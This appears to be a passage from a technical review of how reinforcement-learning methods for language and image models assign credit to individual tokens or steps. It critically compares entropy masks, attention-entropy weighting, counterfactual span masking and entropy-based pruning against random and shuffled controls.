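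Here, s is the probability that the next token is scaffolding. Papamichalis and Ruane give an example of two positions whose content entropies are 0.08 and 1.34. The other figures below are illustrative.

| Position | s | Scaffolding or content? | Which scaffolding? | Which content? | Total entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a new thought | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 1.63 |
| Middle of a calculation | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.31 | 1.41 |

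An entropy mask would rank the first position higher, although the policy's uncertainty there is mainly over six ways to begin saying nearly the same thing. Its uncertainty at the second position is about the calculation.

Papamichalis and Ruane measured 13 models with up to 3 billion parameters. In models trained on mathematics or distilled from a stronger reasoning model, uncertainty about scaffolding drove the entropy at 26% to 41% of the positions in the top fifth by entropy. In the older GPT-2 and Pythia models, the share was at most 3%. In the distilled model, only 57% to 60% of the positions in the top fifth stayed there when they ranked positions by content entropy alone.

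Connectives may still be important. In the distilled model, the connective carried 1.16 bits of information about the first content token after it, more than the result of a coin toss. "Wait" and "so" may therefore lead to different continuations, which is a reason to doubt the hand labels that counted linking words as insignificant. But this is also an association, and it covers only the next content token.

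Two scores can also correlate well overall but differ in which items they rank highest. Papamichalis and Ruane ranked the sentences of each response by the attention they received, first with all tokens and then with attention renormalised over content. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.75, but the top-ranked sentence differed in 40% of problems. For a method that uses only the top of the list, a high correlation across all positions is therefore weak evidence that two scores are interchangeable.

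Restated answers can also confound comparisons between scores. One common test keeps only the tokens that each score ranks highest, feeds them back to the model and asks for the answer. On GSM8K, the distilled model answered 75.5% of problems correctly when it received its complete reasoning with only the boxed answer removed. When Papamichalis and Ruane also removed every other statement of the correct answer and the final sentence, accuracy fell to 41.2%. Keeping only the last quarter of the text had given 70.6% accuracy, but 79% of those excerpts still contained the answer. Without the restatements, accuracy was 33.3%, and no token-level score beat a random continuous block of text. Some of the drop reflects the loss of real reasoning in the final sentence, so it overstates the amount of copying. Still, a score that favours late tokens can do well in this test because those tokens often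 restate the answer.

### Uncertainty about the answer or variety of method

Even uncertainty about content can mean two quite different things. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, split the entropy of complete responses by whether the answer is right:

H(response) = H(right or wrong?) + p · H(response, if right) + (1 − p) · H(response, if wrong)

Suppose one policy always solves a problem correctly, choosing with equal probability between two methods, each written in a single fixed way. Another policy gives either one fixed correct response or one fixed wrong response, also with equal probability. Both policies have an entropy of 0.69 nats, all of it at the token where their two responses diverge. That token has no effect on the first policy's reward but fully determines the second's. Entropy alone therefore can't show whether a token affects reward, even when there is no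 scaffolding, punctuation or restated answers to complicate the comparison.

Yu and colleagues trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with six reinforcement learning methods, using one random seed for each. In all 12 resulting policies, average token entropy was higher in wrong responses than in right ones. Hard questions could cause both errors and uncertainty, so the researchers also compared right and wrong responses to the same questions. The difference remained clear in 10 of the 12 policies.

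An entropy mask that selects tokens across a whole batch will therefore tend to keep more tokens per response from wrong answers than from correct ones, which can unbalance the upward and downward totals, as in the earlier example. The mask may affect training partly by shifting this balance between rewards and penalties, even if it finds decisive tokens within a response no better than chance.

### Cheap ways to reject a score

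Some quick checks are more useful for rejecting scores than for confirming them. The best-known precedent is *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), which tested maps that supposedly highlight the pixels that influenced an image classifier. Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the classifier's learned parameters with random ones and drew the maps again. Some methods, including Guided Backpropagation, produced almost the same maps, which meant they were mostly picking out edges in the image. Plain gradients passed, but this showed only that their maps depended on what the model had learned, not that they highlighted the pixels that influenced the classifier.

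The LLMLingua-2 classifier sees only the text, so a developer can tell without any computation that its ratings would stay the same if a different policy had written the same words. The ratings may describe the text well, but they can't show which tokens this particular policy depends on. For scores that do come from the policy, a developer can check how well position and token type alone predict them, and whether choosing tokens by score works better than choosing randomly among tokens with the same positions and types. If the scores add nothing to those features, there is no evidence that they measure anything more.

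Correlations that hold up can help researchers choose which experiments are worth running. For example, the link between connectives and the content that follows them is a reason to measure the effect of "wait" in the distilled model, with "so" as the reference action.

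## Training runs that compare weighted with unweighted updates

Most developers defend an importance score by training with it and reporting better benchmark results than an unweighted run. Nearly all the papers in Zhang's audit included such a comparison. This comparison tests whether the weights help training, which no correlation can do. But it doesn't show why they help, because weighting also changes things about an update other than which tokens count most.

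### The 80/20 mask

Wang and colleagues tested their entropy mask on the base versions of Qwen3, a family of language models from Alibaba. They trained on about 17,000 maths problems with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that skips prompts on which all rollouts get the same reward. For each model, they compared a run that used every token with one that used only the most uncertain 20%, keeping all other settings the same. The scores below are averages over six maths benchmarks, with 16 answers per question.

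| Parameters | All tokens | Top 20% by entropy | Gain | Gain on AIME 2025 | Change in response length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 53.7 | 54.2 | +0.5 | +0.8 | +37% |
| 14 billion | 61.4 | 64.4 | +3.0 | +4.8 | +61% |
| 32 billion | 66.6 | 70.7 | +4.1 | +11.0 | +24% |

The gain grows with model size, but most of it comes from two small tests, the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams. AIME is an American mathematics competition with 30 questions a year, so a gain of 11 points is 3.3 more correct answers. The two exams together account for about three quarters of the largest model's gain. On the other four benchmarks, that model gained 1.5 points on average.

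Training the 8-billion-parameter model on only the other 80% of tokens lowered its accuracy sharply. That model did about as well with 10% or 50% of tokens as with 20%. The two larger models did slightly worse with 10% than with 20%, and clearly worse with all tokens. The mask also improved the largest model's results on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, although the training problems were mostly mathematical.

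Wang and colleagues concluded that uncertain tokens account for nearly all the improvement from RLVR, and that the rest contribute little or may even hinder it. Because the 20% mask also kept the policy's average entropy higher than the other shares did, they think it works by maintaining exploration.

The failure of the low-entropy run shows where the learning signal is, but it is weaker evidence than it looks about which tokens decide the answer. When an update makes a sampled token more likely, the push on that token is proportional to the advantage times 1 − p, where p is its current probability. In a correct rollout with an advantage of +0.75, a token with probability 0.4 gets a push of 0.45, and one with probability 0.999 gets a push of 0.00075. The policy therefore can't learn much from tokens it was almost certain to write, even if the answer depends on them.

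### A random fifth of the tokens

None of these runs shows whether a fifth of the tokens chosen at random would do as well. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, included such a run in a study of a different score, attention entropy. It measures how widely a token spreads its attention over the text so far:

attention entropy of token t = −Σⱼ a(t, j) · log a(t, j) / log N

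Here a(t, j) is the attention from token t to position j, averaged over the heads in one layer, and N is the number of positions the token can attend to. The score is 0 if all the attention goes to one position and 1 if it is spread evenly over all N positions. A token that divides its attention equally among 4 of 100 positions scores 0.30.

Li and colleagues ranked the tokens within each response and trained Qwen3-8B-Base on different fifths of them. The figures after ± are standard deviations across runs.

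| Tokens in the update | AIME | Average of four maths benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5.83 | 34.39 ± 0.47 |
| Random 20% | 8.12 | 33.70 ± 0.71 |
| 20% with the highest token entropy | 1.84 | 34.35 ± 1.14 |
| 20% with the most concentrated attention | 5.60 | 31.72 ± 0.43 |
| 20% with the most diffuse attention, all eight runs | 4.62 | 22.10 ± 10.64 |
| The three of those runs that did not collapse | 12.31 | 35.80 ± 0.82 |

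The run that used a random fifth of the tokens kept 98% of the full run's average. This is plausible because a random sample of tokens gives the same gradient on average as all of them, with some added noise. Li and colleagues derive that the squared error of a 20% sample is about 4/T times the average squared gradient of a single token, where T is the number of tokens, so the error is small when responses are long.

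The entropy mask beat the random mask by 0.65 points, which is less than the spread between the entropy mask's runs. On AIME, the entropy mask did much worse than the random mask, which beat full training by 2.3 points. A developer who tested only on AIME could therefore have concluded that random importance scores improve training.

This result doesn't refute the gains that Wang and colleagues found in larger models. At this size, Wang and colleagues gained only half a point. They also chose tokens across a batch, while Li and colleagues chose them within each response. Li and colleagues' runs were much weaker too. Their unmasked model scored 5.83 on AIME, while Wang and colleagues reached 33.3 on the 2024 exam from the same base model, with a longer response limit. But the comparison does show that matching full training with a fifth of the tokens is poor evidence that those tokens are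 special.

Li and colleagues also checked whether attention entropy is a proxy for something simpler, such as position or token entropy. Training on the first fifth of each response almost failed, and training on the last fifth did better but stayed well below the full run. The correlation between attention entropy and token entropy was only −0.19 over 97,995 tokens. The paper describes a stricter test, using random masks matched to the selected tokens by type and position, but reports no results for it.

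Li and colleagues' most practical method gives every token a weight between 0 and 1. Over 80 training steps, it shifts from favouring tokens with concentrated attention to favouring those with diffuse attention. It averaged 37.15 over three random seeds, against 34.39 without weights. They attribute the gain to a stable start followed by exposure to more volatile but useful signals. However, the reverse order averaged 36.85, so most of the average gain doesn't depend on the order this explanation requires. Order did matter on AIME, where the original order scored 9.75 and the reverse scored 3.78.

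The weights in this method also shrink the update, because they never exceed one and the method still divides by the total number of tokens. Halfway through the transition, every token has a weight of one half. Running the same schedule on shuffled scores would show how much of the gain comes from the changing size of the updates.

### Four quadrants of reward and entropy

A mask by entropy treats correct and wrong answers alike. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*, separated the two. They start from an inequality:

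I(next token; reward | text so far) ≤ token entropy

The left side is the average amount of information that the next token gives about the reward. It can't exceed the policy's uncertainty about that token, measured as entropy, so tokens the policy was almost sure to write reveal little about the outcome on average. Entropy is described by He and colleagues as a ceiling, not an estimate. The ceiling applies only to an average over the policy's own choices, so a word with probability 0.999 may still matter a great deal compared with the one word that would have ruined the answer.

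To find out where updates help most, one study split tokens into four groups by whether the response was correct and whether the token's entropy was above or below average. It then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one group at a time, with two runs per group.

With correct responses, training on low-entropy tokens took 5.5 times as many steps as training on high-entropy tokens to reach the same accuracy on AIME 2024. It also reduced variety. The share of problems with at least one correct answer in 32 attempts was 12% lower, and with 256 attempts the model did worse than before training. With wrong responses, training on high-entropy tokens was also faster, by a factor of about 1.5. Training only on wrong responses preserved more of the policy's entropy than training only on correct ones.

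Uncertain tokens receive larger updates, which could partly explain the differences in speed. The loss of variety is harder to explain this way. It suggests that rewarding a policy for what it already does with confidence makes its answers less varied.

He and colleagues turned these findings into a method called HAPO, which enlarges the advantage of high-entropy tokens and shrinks that of low-entropy tokens without changing its sign. With their settings, every weight on the advantage lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 48.6 on six benchmarks with HAPO and 47.2 with DAPO. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 57.0 with HAPO and 55.1 with DAPO. HAPO's lead over plain GRPO was larger, but some baselines, including a GRPO model, were released models that other groups had trained.

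He and colleagues then switched the adjustment off for one quadrant at a time, averaging three trials. The score fell by 0.5 to 1.4 points, with the largest drops for the two high-entropy quadrants. But the four drops add up to 4.0 points, while the whole method gained only 1.4 over DAPO. Either the quadrants depend strongly on one another or much of each drop is noise. The spread between trials would settle this, but they don't report it.

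### Improbable words at confident positions

Zhihe Yang and colleagues (2025) warned against letting low-probability tokens dominate the update, because the large gradients of these tokens can destabilise training. This seems to conflict with the advice of Wang and colleagues, since a policy tends to write low-probability tokens at the high-entropy positions Wang and colleagues favour, yet both groups reported gains.

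Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tokens Matter?*, point out that entropy describes a position, while probability describes the token that the policy happened to draw there. Their Relative Surprisal Index (RSI) combines the two:

RSI = 1 + log p / H

Here p is the probability of the token and H is the entropy at its position. The index is zero when the token is as surprising as the policy's average choice at that position. It approaches one for very predictable tokens and has no lower limit. For example, if a token has probability 0.1 and the policy was choosing among ten equally likely words, H is 2.30 and the RSI is 0, so the choice was ordinary. If one other word had probability 0.9 instead, H is 0.33 and the RSI is −6.1, so the token was a rare departure from a confident prediction.

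Lv and colleagues train only on tokens with an RSI between −6 and an upper limit slightly below one. They would keep the first of these two tokens and drop the second. This reconciles the two pieces of advice, since the update keeps uncertain positions but excludes very unlikely choices at confident ones. They also prove that the RSI determines how the size of a token's gradient changes relative to entropy when the model's preference for that token shifts slightly. The proof covers only the gradient, not whether the token affected the answer.

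Compared with GRPO, the filter raised average accuracy by 2.1, 3.3 and 2.2 points in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. It also shortened the responses, so longer answers can't explain these gains. All three models did worse with fixed probability bands, such as 0.1 to 0.9, than with GRPO. This is evidence that filtering alone isn't enough.

But the upper limit differed between the models, and each was the best of three on the same benchmarks:

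| Model | Limit 0.8 | Limit 0.9 | Limit 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | +0.40 | +0.54 | +2.10 |
| 3 billion | +0.92 | +3.30 | +0.78 |
| 7 billion | +2.19 | +0.08 | +1.06 |

All nine results are positive, averaging 1.3 points. But in the largest model, the gain nearly vanishes when the limit rises from 0.8 to 0.9, then partly returns at 0.95. A real effect of the limit would probably change more smoothly. Lv and colleagues used one fixed seed, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

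### The entropy mask in other hands

Three of these studies also reran an entropy mask, which keeps the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, as a baseline for their own methods. They used different benchmarks, so only the score differences within each study can be compared across studies.

| Study | Starting model | Without mask | With mask | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 34.39 | 34.35 | −0.04 |
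| He and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.2 | 47.9 | +0.7 |
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 29.05 | 29.88 | +0.83 |
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 18.53 | 17.86 | −0.67 |
| He and colleagues | DeepScaleR-1.5B | 55.1 | 53.7 | −1.4 |
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.15 | 11.64 | −0.51 |

The mask slightly hurt all three models below 7 billion parameters, which fits the claim by Wang and colleagues that it helps larger models more. But if these runs vary as much as those of Li and colleagues, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about one point, so none of the six results is clearly different from zero. The results also don't test the large gains, which appeared only at 14 and 32 billion parameters.

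### Denoising mistakes that later steps repair

The same problem arises in image generators, which take far fewer actions, often about ten denoising steps. Flow-matching models learn which direction to move in to turn noise into an image. Flow-GRPO, which adapts GRPO to these models, adds randomness to each step so that the model can explore, but it still gives every step equal credit.

Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, object that this rewards mistakes. An early step may give an object the wrong colour and a later one may correct it. If the final picture scores well, training reinforces both steps. They instead estimate the finished picture from each unfinished one, using five denoising steps without added randomness, and score that estimate with the reward model. A step's gain is the estimated reward after it minus the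 estimated reward before it.

Li and colleagues, a different group, present a method called OTCA in *Learning to Credit the Right Steps*. OTCA measures how similar each unfinished image is to the finished one. To weight the steps, it takes the increase in similarity at each step, counts decreases as almost zero, and divides each result by their total. The invented example below applies both methods to an image whose second step is a mistake. Before the first step, the estimated reward is 0.60 and the similarity is 0.10.

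| Step | Estimated reward after it | Gain | Similarity after it | OTCA weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | +0.10 | 0.50 | 0.4 |
| 2 (mistake) | 0.55 | −0.15 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 3 (repair) | 0.80 | +0.25 | 0.80 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.90 | +0.10 | 1.00 | 0.2 |

Equal credit would reinforce the mistake whenever the picture's reward beat its group's average. OTCA would ignore the mistake, and the gain would penalise it. Similarity to the final image measures how far a step moved the picture towards its final state, not whether the step improved it, so OTCA still relies on the finished picture's reward to judge whether the step was good. A mistake that no later step repairs also moves the picture towards its final state, so it may receive a large weight.

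Gains come closer to the effect of a step as defined earlier. If each estimate equalled the average final reward from that point, the gain would be the step's standard advantage. To the extent that the estimates differ from that average, the method may penalise a step that looks worse now but allows a better picture later. Savani and colleagues tried giving steps partial credit for later gains, but this worked less well than the simple version.

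With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, gains raised the reward faster than Flow-GRPO in all four settings and ended higher in three. Gains were usually faster in clock time too, despite the extra computation. The finished models differed less. GenEval checks whether pictures contain the right objects, colours and positions. Both methods scored 0.60 on it without guidance, a technique that steers images more strongly towards the prompt. With guidance, gains scored 0.71 and Flow-GRPO 0.68.

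Some of the speed may come from weighting stages, as TempFlow-GRPO does, rather than from judging individual steps. Early gains are larger because early steps determine the composition. Savani and colleagues preserved this difference by normalising all steps together, and learning slowed when they normalised each step separately. A training run that multiplied Flow-GRPO's ordinary advantage by the average size of the gains at each stage could separate the two explanations.

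OTCA also changes how several rewards combine, such as visual quality and agreement with the prompt, so comparing the complete method with GRPO can't show what the step weights contribute. For each image, OTCA uses the mixture of advantages closest to zero. If one reward gives an advantage of +0.6 and another gives −0.2, a mixture of one quarter and three quarters cancels them, and the image would contribute nothing. An extra term counteracts this when the advantages have a positive sum.

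### What else can produce a gain

The alternative explanation that is easiest to overlook is a change in update size. After masking 80% of tokens, a developer can divide the total loss by the number of all tokens or by the number kept. Dividing by the number kept makes each remaining token count five times as much. Li and colleagues tried both in the attention-entropy study. Training on concentrated tokens was stable either way. Training on diffuse tokens was weak when they divided by all tokens and erratic when they divided by those kept, so rescaling alone didn't cause the failure. Lv and colleagues' filter divides by the number of tokens kept, while their GRPO baseline divides by all of them. Common optimisers such as AdamW cancel much of a constant change in gradient size, but not one that varies during training. Tuning the learning rate of the unweighted run is a useful check.

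Longer responses give the policy more tokens to train on and more room to reason in a test. Wang and colleagues' mask lengthened answers at every model size. When they raised their 32-billion-parameter model's response limit from 20,480 to 29,696 tokens and continued training with the same mask, its AIME 2024 score rose from 63.5 to 68.1. That 4.6-point gain is more than half the 7.7 points they had attributed to the mask on that exam. A comparison at equal length shows whether the policy reasons better or only for longer. But a good score may help by lengthening responses, so finding no gain at equal length wouldn't prove the score useless.

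A mask can also move credit between responses. A batch-wide entropy threshold does this when it keeps more tokens from wrong answers than from right ones. Wang and colleagues observed that their mask preserved entropy and interpreted this as better exploration, but He and colleagues found that penalties also preserve entropy. Keeping the same share of tokens in every response would remove the imbalance between right and wrong answers.

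The random seed matters most when training is unstable. Of the eight runs on diffuse tokens, five collapsed and the other three scored more than twice as high on AIME as full training. A developer who did only one run would have had a three-in-eight chance of seeing an impressive result.

### Controls that separate the explanations

Each of the following controls leaves some of these explanations in place and removes others.

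| Control | What it holds fixed | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random mask of equal size | Number of tokens and the rule for averaging them | Whether any sparse selection would do |
| Scores shuffled within each response | The set of weights and each response's total weight | Whether the gain comes from the weights' sizes or the balance between responses |
| Random tokens matched to the selected ones | Position, token type and probability | Whether simpler features explain the gain |
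| Several seeds for both runs | Everything except random draws | Whether the gain exceeds normal variation |
| A second model family | The method and its settings | Whether the gain depends on one family's habits |

A shuffled score is a better control than a random mask for methods that use graded weights. Reversing the ranking is a harsher test still, and the CreditFilter experiments included both random and reversed versions. Only matching tokens on probability controls for gradient size. With shuffling or a random mask, the selected tokens may still be less probable than the random ones and so produce larger gradients.

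The last control is largely missing for language models. Every model in the comparisons above belongs to the Qwen family or, like DeepScaleR-1.5B, descends from it. Wang and colleagues also tried Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, but it solved only about 1% of the training problems, so they first had to train it on 10,000 correct solutions by Qwen3-32B. It had therefore learned to imitate Qwen before the comparison began. Training with the mask still gave better results, but the scores were so low that Wang and colleagues call the result less convincing.

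The compute required is one reason for the gaps. Li and colleagues used about 576 GPU-hours for each full run of a model with 8 billion parameters. Comparing unweighted, weighted, random and shuffled runs, with three seeds each in two model families, would take 24 runs and nearly 14,000 GPU-hours. That is about as much as Li and colleagues estimate for their entire study, including failed and preliminary runs.

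## Masking, deleting and replacing parts of a response

A researcher can test which tokens an answer depended on by removing or overwriting one part of a finished response and measuring how much less likely the model becomes to give the same answer. Each part needs only one extra pass through the model, because the model doesn't have to write a new response. This test is more direct and takes less compute than comparing training runs, which can take hundreds of GPU-hours each and still can't identify those tokens.

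The text after the missing part stays the same, so the test measures how much the answer depends on that part given the later text. This differs from the effect defined earlier, in which the policy takes a different action and continues from there. For example, the word "however" may have sent a solution in a new direction, but deleting it may change very little when the later text already follows that direction.

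### Counterfactual importance weighting

Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Credit*, turned this test into a training method. It splits each response into reasoning and a final answer, then uses pattern matching to find up to ten spans of reasoning, such as equations, intermediate calculations and sentences. It overwrites one span at a time with copies of the padding token, which normally fills out short texts in a batch, and computes:

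importance(span) = log P(answer | full reasoning) − log P(answer | reasoning with the span masked)

The answer here is the one the response gave, right or wrong. The slow version of OAR, from Li and colleagues, overwrites single tokens in much the same way. Khandoga and colleagues estimate that masking every token would take 200 to 500 passes per response, while masking spans takes 5 to 10.

The method rescales the scores within each response so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, and sets the weight to 0.5 + 3.5 × the rescaled score. Tokens outside the spans keep a weight of 1, and answer tokens get 1.5. In one example, a buffet has 36 dishes. Three of them contain mango salsa, a sixth of them contain fresh mango and one contains mango jelly. Oliver avoids mango but can pick it out of two dishes, so he can eat 28. The weights below are calculated from the formula above.

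| Masked span | Importance | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| "Break down the problem step by step" | 387 | 1.92 |
| Dishes with mango salsa: 3 | 211 | 1.04 |
| Fresh mango: 1/6 × 36 = 6 | 806 | 4.00 |
| Total mango: 6 + 3 + 1 = 10 | 646 | 3.20 |
| Final: 36 − 10 + 2 = 28 | 102 | 0.50 |
| Oliver can eat 28 dishes | 190 | 0.94 |

The importance figures are far too large to be plain log-probabilities of a two-digit number, so only their relative sizes mean much. Khandoga and colleagues find the ranking sensible because the fraction produces a number that the problem doesn't give, while the final subtraction is mechanical. But the opening filler phrase ranks third, above every fact copied from the problem. The last two spans both contain the answer, so at least one "28" remains for the model to copy whichever span the method masks. Lost information therefore doesn't easily explain the large drops for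 the earlier spans.

### What inverting the scores can confirm

Khandoga and colleagues trained three models on GSM8K, using three random seeds per setting. They compared the measured weights with plain DAPO, with random weights, and with inverted weights that favour the lowest-scoring spans. The table gives accuracy on the test questions, with standard deviations across seeds.

| Model | Inverted | Random | Unweighted | Measured |
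|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.9 ± 0.9 | 82.5 ± 0.5 | 83.4 ± 0.6 | 84.3 ± 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 85.3 ± 0.3 | 85.8 ± 0.8 | 85.6 ± 0.2 | 86.7 ± 0.2 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 76.4 ± 1.5 | 78.1 ± 0.6 | 78.2 ± 0.6 | 78.9 ± 0.3 |

Training with the measured weights outperforms unweighted training on all three models, including one outside the Qwen family. The gains are about one point each, and only the gain on Qwen2.5-3B is statistically significant at the end of training (p = 0.002, compared with 0.11 and 0.13 for the others).

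The harm from inversion shows only that the measured order works better than its reverse. Khandoga and colleagues argue that it confirms that their scores capture genuine causal structure, but any score that tends to favour useful spans, for whatever reason, would pass this test. The measured order could even be no better than chance, if the inverted run did badly because it neglected the equations.

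Comparing against a random order is therefore more informative. The measured weights beat the random ones by 1.8, 0.9 and 0.8 points. With three seeds, the standard errors of these differences are roughly 0.4 to 0.5, so the advantage is clear for the smallest model and marginal for the other two. On Llama3.2-3B, the measured weights finished 2.5 points above the inverted ones, but 1.7 of those points came from the inverted run scoring below the random one.

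The random control is also weaker than it sounds, because it draws a separate weight between 0.5 and 4 for every token. Over a span of 20 tokens these weights average about 2.25, give or take 0.23, so every span gets nearly the same average weight. The control roughly matches the size of the updates under the measured weights, which average between 2 and 2.5, but it doesn't test whether boosting a few whole spans at random would help. Shuffling the measured scores among the spans of each response would have tested that.

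Span length is another possible explanation. Longer spans tended to have higher importance scores (a correlation of 0.56), and masking a longer span inserts more padding. Weighting spans by length would avoid the extra passes, which added between 32% and 74% to training time. If it worked as well, there would be little reason to measure importance.

### Support for a wrong answer

The score measures support for whatever answer the response gave, so it doesn't separate good steps from bad ones. Average importance was 221 in correct responses and 235 in wrong ones. Suppose a response correctly works out the six fresh-mango dishes, then makes a mistake in the subtraction and answers 26. If the wrong answer relies most on the fraction, that correct calculation receives four times the ordinary penalty.

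Khandoga and colleagues call a span a distractor if masking it made the answer more likely. They found 481 distractors, or 3.5% of all spans. Of these, 76% were in wrong responses, and they suggest that verbose reasoning is associated with failure. But 83% of all the spans they analysed came from wrong responses, so distractors were more common in correct responses (about 4.9% of spans) than in wrong ones (about 3.2%).

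The method also failed to improve results on MBPP+, a set of short programming problems. Its best checkpoint solved 53.7% of them, compared with 54.2% for the best unweighted checkpoint. Khandoga and colleagues suggest that a program depends on many parts at once, so masking one span gives little information. They also designed their patterns to find arithmetic, not loops or function calls.

### Parts that stand in for each other

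Masking one part at a time gives misleading scores when two parts carry the same information. If a response states a result twice, hiding either copy alone may change nothing, while hiding both prevents the model from reaching the answer. Each copy then scores zero, although the answer depends on having one of them.

*MASS* (2026), which hides parts of a reference solution from a teacher model, deals with this by using Shapley values. These average the effect of hiding a part over the possible combinations of other parts already hidden. If a part appears twice, hiding one copy has no effect when the other is visible and the full effect when it isn't, so each copy gets half the credit. The number of combinations doubles with each added part, so *MASS* estimates the values from a sample.

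Another approach is to delete steps until no more can be removed. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) applied this to mathematical reasoning by five models. They first removed any step that gave away the answer on its own. They then deleted steps one by one, keeping each deletion only if the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts and the remaining text was still reasonably probable as a response to the problem.

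They compared three orders for deleting steps. One used gradients to estimate how much each step influenced later ones, another used rankings by the language model Gemini-2.5-Pro, and the third was random. A better order should leave fewer steps at the end. Across ten combinations of model and dataset, the gradient order left 18% to 31% of the steps, the random order 22% to 33%, and Gemini's order 31% to 43%. The gradient order left fewer steps than the random order in nine of the ten combinations, usually by two to four percentage points. Gemini's order left more than the random order in all ten.

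The comparison isn't quite even, since the random search tried deleting every step, while the other two methods started from a preselected set. Still, random deletion came close to the best method. A set of steps that is sufficient and contains no unnecessary steps can look like the essential core of a solution even when the order of deletion was arbitrary.

### Pruning by entropy

Researchers who want shorter reasoning have also used token entropy to decide what to delete, but they disagree about whether to delete the high-entropy or the low-entropy parts. Candussio, Scalena and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models*, compared both options with random deletion. They took finished reasoning from six models in the gpt-oss, Gemma 4 and Qwen3 families, kept a fraction of it in the original order, and asked for an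 immediate answer. Retention is the resulting accuracy divided by the accuracy with the full reasoning.

When they deleted at least half of gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME 2025, the model retained 78% to 90% of its accuracy with randomly chosen sentences, 60% to 89% with the highest-entropy sentences, and 40% to 79% with the lowest-entropy ones. They repeated the comparison for all six models on AIME 2025 and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, averaging over all levels of deletion. Selecting by entropy did worse than random selection in 22 of the 24 comparisons and negligibly better in the other two.

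In an earlier study on 50 test problems, Zeju Li and colleagues found that deleting up to 80% of low-entropy steps left accuracy unchanged, while random deletion sharply reduced it. Candussio and colleagues also found that heavy pruning preserved accuracy, but random selection did as well or better.

Some of this robustness may come from restated answers, which the selection rules don't exclude and which also confounded Papamichalis and Ruane's test. If the answer appears in five sentences, a random half of the reasoning has about a 97% chance of including at least one of them. So high retention under random deletion doesn't show that the reasoning itself was unnecessary.

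Entropy looked better in the single-token results. On maths problems, keeping low-entropy tokens usually beat keeping random ones, except with the gpt-oss models, but the advantage mostly disappeared on other subjects. Candussio and colleagues traced the advantage to numeric tokens, which tend to have low entropy because the model chooses among only ten digits when the context requires a number. In mathematics, these tokens also contain much of the content.

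To check this, they kept only the low-entropy tokens that weren't numbers, and then only the numbers. As plain text, both selections did much worse than the full low-entropy selection. One problem was to find the smallest positive perfect cube that is the sum of three consecutive integers. The model correctly answered 27 when given a tenth of its reasoning, chosen by low entropy. It answered 729 when given only the digits, even though "27" appeared several times among them. The model evidently needed the connecting symbols to interpret the numbers.

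### Restoring the original activations

Candussio and colleagues separated the two problems with activation patching. They ran the model on the complete reasoning and saved its internal state at every token and layer. They then ran it on the shortened text, but replaced the internal state at each remaining token with the saved one. A remaining "6" therefore carried whatever the model had computed at that point, including information from the removed text.

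The table gives the share of tokens each selection had to keep to retain 90% of full accuracy on AIME 2025, averaged over the six models.

| Tokens kept | Text only | Activations restored |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Never reached | 9% |
| Lowest entropy | 47% | 22% |
| Random | 73% | 32% |
| Lowest entropy, without numbers | Never reached | 70% |
| Highest entropy | 93% | 78% |

With activations restored, numbers alone outperformed the whole low-entropy selection, and low-entropy tokens without numbers did worse than random tokens. This is good evidence that the advantage came from the numbers rather than from low entropy itself.

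The restored activations draw on the entire text, so the 9% figure does not prove that a few tokens contain all the reasoning. This is also why results with random tokens improved so much. Candussio and colleagues conclude that information is spread across the reasoning, and that no simple rule picks out a small set of tokens that contains it.

These experiments tested compression, not training. High-entropy tokens may be easy to delete from a finished text because the policy's choice can be inferred from the words that follow, yet they may still be the best places to change the policy's behaviour. The results don't contradict the training gains from Wang and colleagues' entropy mask, but they undermine one possible explanation for those gains, that uncertain tokens hold most of a solution's content.

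### Rock tokens

A researcher can also forbid the policy to use a particular token while it writes a response. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?*, did this after on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes responses and a larger teacher supplies a target distribution for every token. At the end of training, the student's predictions still differed strongly from the teacher's on some tokens, including line breaks, brackets and sentence openers such as "So". These tokens, which the paper calls rock tokens, made up about 18% of a typical response.

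Jiang and colleagues set the probability of each of 200 candidate tokens to zero throughout a test. They counted a token as necessary if accuracy fell by at least one point and the fall was statistically significant at the 5% level. Seven tokens (3.5%) met this standard on MATH-500 and three (1.5%) on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. No token met it on both. The size of the effect had almost no correlation with any of nine measures such as entropy, frequency and loss, and no correlation on either test exceeded 0.075 in either direction.

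Jiang and colleagues give a large caveat to those percentages in an appendix. With 200 candidates and a 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about ten significant results on each test, and no individual token's result remains significant after correcting for this. They rely instead on all ten significant changes being falls in accuracy, which would happen by chance about once in 500 times if the changes were independent. But they measured every change against the same baseline accuracy, so a baseline that happened to be slightly high would shift all the changes downwards.

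The tokens flagged on MATH-500 include "certain", "tech" and "arms" but no digits, which is another reason for doubt. All ten digits are among the top 100 rock tokens, and the 200 candidates should include them all. Forbidding "7" ought to ruin every answer that contains a 7, so it's hard to see how the ban could have worked as described without flagging any digits. If most of the measured effects are noise, the lack of correlation with entropy is also uninformative, because noise doesn't correlate with anything.

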